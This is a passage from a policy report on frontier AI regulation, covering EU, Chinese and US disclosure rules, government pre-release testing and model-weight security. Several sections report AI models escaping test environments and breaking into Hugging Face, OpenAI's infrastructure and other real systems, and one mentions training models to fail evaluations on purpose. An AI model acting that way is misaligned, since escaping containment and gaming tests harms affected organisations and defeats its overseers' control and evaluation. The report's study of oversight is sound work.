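The Commission used its power to request information within a month of getting it. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked leading developers about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reported that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and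 Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, and legal experts dispute whether the Act covers such cases.

It is also unclear whether recipients had to answer the requests. Mondaq calls them legally binding and dates them 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". When the AI Office investigates AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. For models, however, the Act allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request and makes no exception for simple ones, so a developer that ignored the letter could be fined.

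### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of the model's size or the company's revenue. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the cyberspace authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most general chatbots.

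An earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms requires the provider to file within ten working days of starting the service, include a report assessing its own algorithm, and file any change within ten working days. Regulators also review a generative service before its public launch. A 2024 technical standard shows what they look for. It called for companies to sample their training data for illegal content, keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and have their models give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions sampled from it.

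The fines in the algorithm regulation are small, at most 100,000 yuan, but the authorities can suspend a service, and companies cannot lawfully release an unapproved chatbot to the public. The regime is therefore strict about the content that products show users, but it gives officials little information about powerful models that companies use only internally. The American states' quarterly summaries cover those models.

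### The White House Accord and Congress

The White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, is voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump called it morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

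Under the Accord, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to send the reports to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the text sets no single testing method. Because the reports go to the board, the Accord creates an internal control system and gives the government no regular information.

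At the White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to some deadlines. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls. The board committees should also meet by that day to review compliance, though CNA quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" do this. There is no penalty for missing a deadline. If a company falsely announced that it had met one, the state laws against false statements about managing catastrophic risk might apply.

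The November 2026 elections have not yet changed any of these duties. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the new members take their seats in January, and published accounts up to early December show no enacted federal law overriding the state ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the bill. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes.

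Such a bill would be hard to enact because the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are fewer than the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and their majorities in both houses fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Developers should plan for the state duties to apply throughout 2027.

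| Regime | Who it covers | Main documents and recipients | How often | Highest penalty | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation on request; under the Code, framework and Model Reports to the AI Office | At release, then at least every six months for most of the leading models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Little from the AI Office, much from the public |
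| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Framework and transparency reports to the public; internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Yearly review; each release; quarterly | $1 million per violation | Trade secrets, security details, and matters of public safety or national security |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same, with summaries to the Department of Financial Services; disclosure statement | Same; statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million | Same |
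| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, with summaries to the emergency management agency; disclosure statement; audit report from 2028 | Same; statement and audit yearly | $1 million, then $3 million | Same, including in the audit report |
| China | Generative AI services for the public that could influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing to the cyberspace authorities | Before or at launch, and after changes | Suspension; small fines | Little from the authorities |
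| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal and external audit reports to the board | Regularly, with no set interval | None | Everything, from outsiders |

### One developer's calendar for 2027

A hypothetical California developer had $2 billion in revenue in 2026. It plans to release a new model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, on 3 May 2027, and it still sells Europeans a model released in early 2025. It signed the EU Code and the Accord and, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, runs a public chatbot in China.

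| Date | What the developer owes | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | Disclosure statements | New York and Illinois |
| 1 January | A framework that meets New York's wording | Public |
| 31 January | Board committee meeting and minimum control standards (voluntary) | Its own board |
| February, when it learns that the new model will pass 10^25 operations | Notification within two weeks | European Commission |
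| End of March, June, September and December | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | California, New York and Illinois |
| Before the new model's launch in China | Security assessment and filing, then algorithm details within ten working days of launch | Cyberspace authorities |
| 3 May | Transparency report and training-data summary | Public |
| 3 May | Model Report, with technical documentation ready on request | AI Office |
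| 2 August | Full EU documentation for the older model, as its transition period ends | AI Office on request; public summary |
| Early November | Updated Model Report | AI Office |
| By 31 December | Yearly framework review and renewed Illinois statement | Public and Illinois |

The developer can meet a good part of this list by reusing documents. It can send the same quarterly summary to all three states, so four summaries a year cover twelve submissions. It can use one framework for the states and the EU if the framework also sets out the allocation of responsibilities and covers the EU's wider range of risks, including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It is most efficient to write the full Model Report for the AI Office first and cut it down into the public system card, which also serves as the transparency report in the states.

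A developer has to prepare its Chinese filings separately because they focus on prohibited content, though it can reuse the basic description of the model. It provides the same facts in its disclosure statements for New York and Illinois, but has to renew the Illinois one twice as often.

Reuse also creates a risk for the developer. If the developer tells the AI Office about a serious weakness but omits it from the American system card, the difference could be used as evidence that the public version was misleading. A single record of what the developer removed for each recipient, and why, would help it answer that charge. The developer should also choose an Accord auditor that meets Illinois's conditions, since the same firm could then do both jobs from 2028. Illinois will not accept an auditor that has a financial interest in the developer or whose fee depends on the result.

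### How a recipient can check a report

The Illinois audit gives an outsider the most access to a developer's records. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The audit report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and to send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the engrossed text allows redactions even then, so the auditor may know things that the state does not.

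The audit also covers only compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, and the auditor need not test the model. A developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it exactly could pass. The developer also hires the auditor, as under the Accord, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient, despite the Illinois conditions on independence.

Employees can reveal what a company left out of its documents. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing staff who report to the authorities a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to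 a punishment, California also requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who notices that a published test result is wrong has to rely on general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees also depend on general law. The European Commission has opened a confidential reporting tool for technology workers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

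Penalties for false statements deter outright lies better than omissions. The three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that tested its model poorly and honestly reported a reassuring result would probably not be penalized. The EU can fine a company for an incomplete answer as well as a false one, so a company could be fined for leaving out information even if everything it reported was true.

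Officials also need staff who can recognise an implausible answer. The AI Office added 38 people in the summer of 2026, according to Financial Express, and can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts. New York can charge developers for its office's costs, including specialists, but SB 53 does not let California's emergency office charge such a fee. Neither state will receive the figures needed for Belfield's consistency check, because the quarterly summaries cover risks from internal use and need not include training plans.

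Regulators could learn more by comparing what one company tells each of them. New York's office may pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies, but California's law provides for forwarding only incident reports and employees' reports. Matching summaries would show only that the company had told both offices the same thing. Someone outside the company has to repeat the tests to find out whether the results are right. The AI Office has the legal power to do that, but none of the three state laws gives a state agency the same power.

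## Giving a government access to an unreleased model

In the United States, federal officials can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Pre-release access, which allows an outside body to test a model before customers can use it, therefore began with voluntary agreements between companies and testing institutes. In June 2026, an executive order added a second, partly classified process. This process is also voluntary, but the government has since used other powers in ways that make refusing risky for developers.

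### How an evaluation proceeds

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the government and the developer. CAISI announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). The agreements gave CAISI access to major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they did not provide for informing the public about the tests and did not cover some frontier developers.

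On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones to match the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, though its list of five leaves out Meta. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including an unspecified number on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

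Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. If a tester asks an ordinary version to break into a network and it refuses, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked on that request. With the safeguards off, the tester can find out whether the model can do it. That ability matters because some users will get past the safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could remove them. Testers also need the ordinary version to measure how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

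In the simplest arrangement, testers send their questions to a model on the developer's machines. This doesn't work when the questions are secret. To test whether a model can find a software flaw that only an intelligence agency knows about, for example, officials would have to reveal details of the flaw to the developer. CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments, which avoids that problem but may put the model on machines the developer does not control.

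Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST describes the changes developers make as voluntary product improvements and mentions no power to delay a release. A developer can apparently choose which findings to address and still release the model on its planned date.

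UK AISI also tests models by invitation. It and its American counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and published a joint report on the model's biological, cyber and software skills and how well its safeguards held up. By September 2026, reported refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic had made this access look fragile. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that working closely with the institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improve, CBS News reported.

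### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set.
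2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

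The threshold depends on what a model can do, unlike the computing thresholds in the state laws and the EU's AI Act. Because the test is classified, a developer may be unable to tell from its own results whether a model is covered. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to trusted partners. Several news reports count them back from the public release, which makes the process look shorter than it may be. The order doesn't limit how long the NSA may take to classify a model or how long the partners may have it before its public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation.

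The section ends by saying that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance", meaning government permission before release. This fits with what some officials reportedly wanted. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a report that they favoured giving the government first access to models but no power to block releases. A contributor to the legal journal Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have required licences without statutory authority, and that the order invoked none.

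However, the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The public lost access to both and got it back only after weeks of negotiation. Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model now have to consider what the government could do if they declined.

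### A sample release calendar

The hypothetical California developer planning a public release on 3 May 2027 could use the order's process as follows. The order sets only the sequence and the 30-day maximum, so the developer chooses the other dates.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| January | The developer asks whether the model is likely to be covered, and negotiates terms of access | How long officials may take to answer |
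| Late February | The NSA's director decides that the model is covered | Where the threshold lies and how much the developer may learn about the result |
| 8 March | Government access begins | Which agencies test the model, and on whose machines |
| 22 March | Testers report their first findings, and the developer starts on fixes | Whether the developer must fix anything |
| 2 April | The developer and officials settle the list of partners | How to choose partners, and who prevails in a disagreement |
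| 5 April | Trusted partners receive the model, 28 days after government access began | How long the partners have it before the public does |
| 3 May | Public release | What happens if officials ask for more time |

Under this schedule, if testers find a serious problem on 1 April, the developer has only four days to fix it before the partners receive the model. The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is long enough to find weaknesses, agree on their severity and fix them. As it reads the order, a developer could release the model after that period even if officials still objected, but would have to expect legal and financial retaliation.

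OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 followed a similar sequence before the framework existed. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. It intended to launch the model for everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave only a small group of trusted partners access that day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change of plan "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI released the model the next day, thirteen days after the partners received it.

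### The framework that the public cannot read

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed selected companies three days later. Officials told the companies that the White House would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The order had called for officials to design the framework "with AI developers", but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. Either the companies contributed without seeing the result, or they had little part in the design.

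Published accounts describe only a few features of the framework. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. According to CBS News, neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or disclose that a company took part. OpenAI did disclose its participation, and its chief executive called the review of its Astra model "productive".

The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though officials told companies that it might cover them later (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The exemption is strange on security grounds because testing before release matters more for these models. A developer can fix or withdraw a released model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot do either once the weights are published.

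Accounts differ on which companies attended the briefing. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Both accounts can be true if officials invited only a few small companies.

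In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could limit what UK AISI can test.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

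Until mid-2026 the developers chose their own early users, Anthropic through Project Glasswing for its Mythos cybersecurity model and OpenAI through a programme called Daybreak. In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that both companies' partner lists would need the government's explicit approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays both the report and a denial from a White House official, who said that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

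One of CNBC's sources linked the change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week. The order calls for a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, but gives it no role in deciding who receives a model, so approving partners would go beyond what the order provides for.

The best evidence of government influence is OpenAI's announcement about GPT-5.6, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It confirms that officials asked for the limited preview and knew who the partners were, but does not establish that they could remove a partner from the list. In June 2026, *What Should Be Done*, a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, nevertheless called the programme an involuntary system of preapproval in practice. The Center for American Progress, which usually criticises the administration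 from the left, reached much the same conclusion in August. Both rely on the treatment of Anthropic as well as OpenAI's statement. They are probably right that a developer would now find it hard to reject a partner that officials wanted or include one they opposed.

The government has good reasons to help choose which companies get access to an unreleased model. It may know which banks and electricity companies are most exposed to attack, or that a company on the developer's list has links to a hostile state.

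Nobody has published criteria for becoming a partner. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might need help, but a small hospital cannot tell whether it qualifies or how to apply. A rejected company has no standard to appeal to. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives early access to its own party's national committee but not the other party's. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but under the present rules it could happen without outsiders noticing.

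### Security reasons for secrecy, and the objections

Mitchell reported that people defending the decision not to publish the framework have cited national security and said the document is still changing. The security argument for keeping the test itself secret is strong. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose or to pass without being any safer, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which capabilities the NSA fears most.

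The case for secrecy is much weaker for the procedure than for the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Attackers would gain little from learning how long each stage lasts, which agencies take part or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a finding. The framework may change, but that is not a good reason for secrecy either, since agencies often publish rules and then revise them.

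Secrecy also favors companies that have seen the rules. The Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* argues that these companies can plan their tests and release dates around the rules, while a smaller competitor has to guess. Industry sources told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer their models because they know too little about the process. That would leave a gap in the government's own security, in addition to any unfairness to the companies.

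The NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models pass it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. However, they do depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the agency they were checking. Adding a reviewer would also take up some of the 30 days.

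The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform, which officials could do without revealing anything about the classified test. For example, the criteria might favour organisations that maintain widely used software or run a hospital network.

Early access creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government system holding sensitive details about many companies' models would attract attackers. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and test results.

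### CAISI's independence

CAISI could in principle check the NSA's judgement, because it is a civilian body that has published its findings in the past, but the order doesn't give it that role. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is only the channel for consulting the Commerce Department. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CAISI has a role in the framework, but it is unclear what that role is.

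The White House has tightened its control over CAISI. In April 2026 it forced out the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order. They also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some other officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

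In October, a White House official said that three senior CAISI staff would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decision-makers. This explanation is reasonable, since a warning about a dangerous model is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

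Even so, the same officials would supervise the testers and help decide how to treat the companies being tested. A finding could embarrass a company the White House favours or help one it dislikes. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but while CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did. The institute also has no permanent basis in law, so a future Commerce Secretary could reorganise it without asking Congress.

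### What the tests can establish

If evaluators watch a model break into a realistic copy of a company network, they have strong evidence that it can carry out such attacks. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions or more time might have let the model succeed.

Suppose a model attempts the same attack 50 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers can lower the figure by running more attempts, but within 30 days they have to choose between testing a few skills thoroughly and many skills lightly.

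The result also applies only to the version that the testers had. A test without safeguards measures what the model can do, but it cannot reveal a weakness in the safeguards. The Commerce Department apparently acted against Anthropic's models in June because another company had warned it of such a weakness, according to the Brennan Center. A developer can also change the model after the test or connect it to new tools. Partly for this reason, CAISI's agreements allow for tests after release, as far as its staff and budget permit.

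AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and tests of them are less mature than tests of single answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. An evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way. To catch such mistakes, evaluators would have to examine every step, which takes far longer.

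The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the threshold and still give dangerous help with a biological weapon. CAISI's evaluations also cover biological and chemical weapons. Neither kind of test is enough to decide whether a release is wise, because that depends partly on how quickly hospitals and banks can repair their systems and on whether attackers can already get something similar. On the day CNBC reported on partner lists, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat GPT-5.6 and Fable on at least one independent benchmark.

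A test shortly before release can also come too late. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A government that waits for a nearly finished model cannot prevent such an accident. To do that, it would need to know how the developer uses and contains its models internally, well before a release date is set.

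## Keeping model weights secure while sharing

The more closely a government examines a model, the closer its staff and computers get to the weights. Evaluators can run most of their tests without a copy of the weights, but every form of access gives a thief something new to attack. How serious this risk is depends on what a thief could do with the weights and how well the developer already protects them.

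### What a thief would gain

A thief who has the weights can skip training, the most expensive part of making a frontier model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 11 trillion words of output. The thief would also need to have enough chips and know the model's architecture, though RAND thinks the structure of the weights might reveal the architecture.

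Nobody supervises how a stolen model is used. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

A developer cannot recall stolen weights, because it cannot find and delete every copy, but it can end other kinds of unauthorised access. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. It could do so because the contractors had no copy of the weights.

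RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

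### Security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone reach model weights. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop, as well as all weaker ones | Some of the defences RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
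| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights while in use, four layers |
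| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

These levels are expert judgements, and RAND says they are not a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. In 2024, RAND believed that nobody could yet reach level 5.

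On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta's (2026) summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3. Anthropic replied that countering state-backed attackers would take more investment, and OpenAI replied that it used multiple layers of protection. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

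The rating fits what Anthropic has published about itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's latest risk report, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, saying no frontier developer could yet stop them. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so a company that excludes the sophisticated ones could well fall a little short of it. Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because its models run in more and more data centres, some better defended than others, and because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive each time it closes a legitimate route to a model's abilities.

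The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a standard that rises as defences improve. Signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. The draft illustrates how a company might apply the standard, using an imaginary developer that encrypts its unreleased weights and limits unmonitored access to them inside the company.

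Real developers' promises can be vaguer. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework in which the developer cites RAND's recommendations and promises to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". They gave the framework zero for measurable security targets, and the word "eventually" sets no deadline. Some developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

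Work on the highest security levels has started. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set level 5 requirements for AI data centres that would still let researchers work productively. *AI Security Priorities* proposes special hardware to hold the weights. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. For now, governments have to plan evaluations of models that a determined state might be able to steal directly from the developer.

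### Ways to let an evaluator in

An outsider can examine a model in at least five ways. The entries below are general judgements, and how carefully a method is carried out can affect security more than the choice of method.

| Form of access | What the evaluator can find out | New path to theft | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a model on the developer's machines | How the model responds to chosen requests, with safeguards on or off | Stolen login details; answers that someone could use to train an imitation | Low, but the developer may see the questions |
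| Deeper access through an interface | How probable the model rated each word, what further training brings out, what happens inside the model | More revealing output; a more complicated interface to defend | Engineering work for the developer |
| Testing on the developer's premises | All of this, plus records and explanations from staff | More people in the building whom a spy could recruit or impersonate | Travel, vetting and supervision |
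| Locked environment run by both sides | The results of tests that both sides have approved | Flaws in the protective hardware or software | Specialist engineers, slower work, little room to improvise |
| A copy on the evaluator's machines | Anything the weights can reveal, using secret tests | A second complete file, with its own staff, suppliers and network | A large computing cluster, and defences as good as the developer's |

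An evaluator who can only query a model may miss an ability that the model has but does not display. An evaluator with deeper access can train the model a little further to see whether the ability appears, and does not need a copy of the weights to do so. RAND recommends copy-resistant interfaces, which let authorised users work with the weights through a few simple operations, none of which reads out the whole file. RAND found that most uses of the weights need only these operations. Such an interface also eases a disagreement among RAND's experts, some of whom thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens.

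Testers at the developer's offices can compare results with internal records and question the engineers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called for independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems. But visitors also learn things that a disk search won't find. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a training method, unlike a file of weights, can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The developer should therefore keep visitors away from work unrelated to their tests.

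Whoever hosts a test also has to contain the model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models, running without cyber safeguards, broke into real computer systems. A misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment had given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face that month also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. A model with these skills, running without safeguards near its own weights, poses some of the same risks as a hostile employee.

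Handing over a copy of the weights carries the most risk of theft, even if the recipient has excellent security. RAND's level 5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, so an isolated government facility might guard its copy better than the developer guards the original, but a thief can attack either site. If, for example, the annual chance of theft is 5% at the developer and 1% at the facility, and the two are independent, the chance of losing the weights from at least one of them is just under 6%. A government should accept that extra risk only for tests that it cannot run anywhere else, such as those with questions too secret for the developer's machines.

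### Evaluation that keeps both sides' data private

Secret questions might not require a copy if both sides can use a secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read them. In outline, an evaluation would proceed as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
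2. The hardware produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded.
3. Each side checks the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, with keys that only the enclave can use.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot by Anthropic, UK AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data that organisations do not want to share. OpenMined also claims the first "double-blind" evaluation of a company's frontier-class model, using its PySyft software, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The mathematical methods behind such work are decades old, but OpenMined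 says that combining them into practical systems has been difficult.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026. The two will use PySyft and later tools to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The findings will inform voluntary standards. NIST gives effects on workers and productivity as examples of what such evaluations might measure. Those evaluations would be far less sensitive than the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. The agreement does not commit CAISI to using these tools in its tests of unreleased models.

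Using an enclave also requires some trust in the company that made the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw encrypting the weights during use as an important next step, but RAND considered the technology unready for production in mid-2024. *AI Security Priorities* still regards this kind of protection as insufficient for highly sensitive national security settings. Enclaves also make it harder for evaluators to investigate strange results, because both sides must approve each new test.

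### Limiting outgoing data

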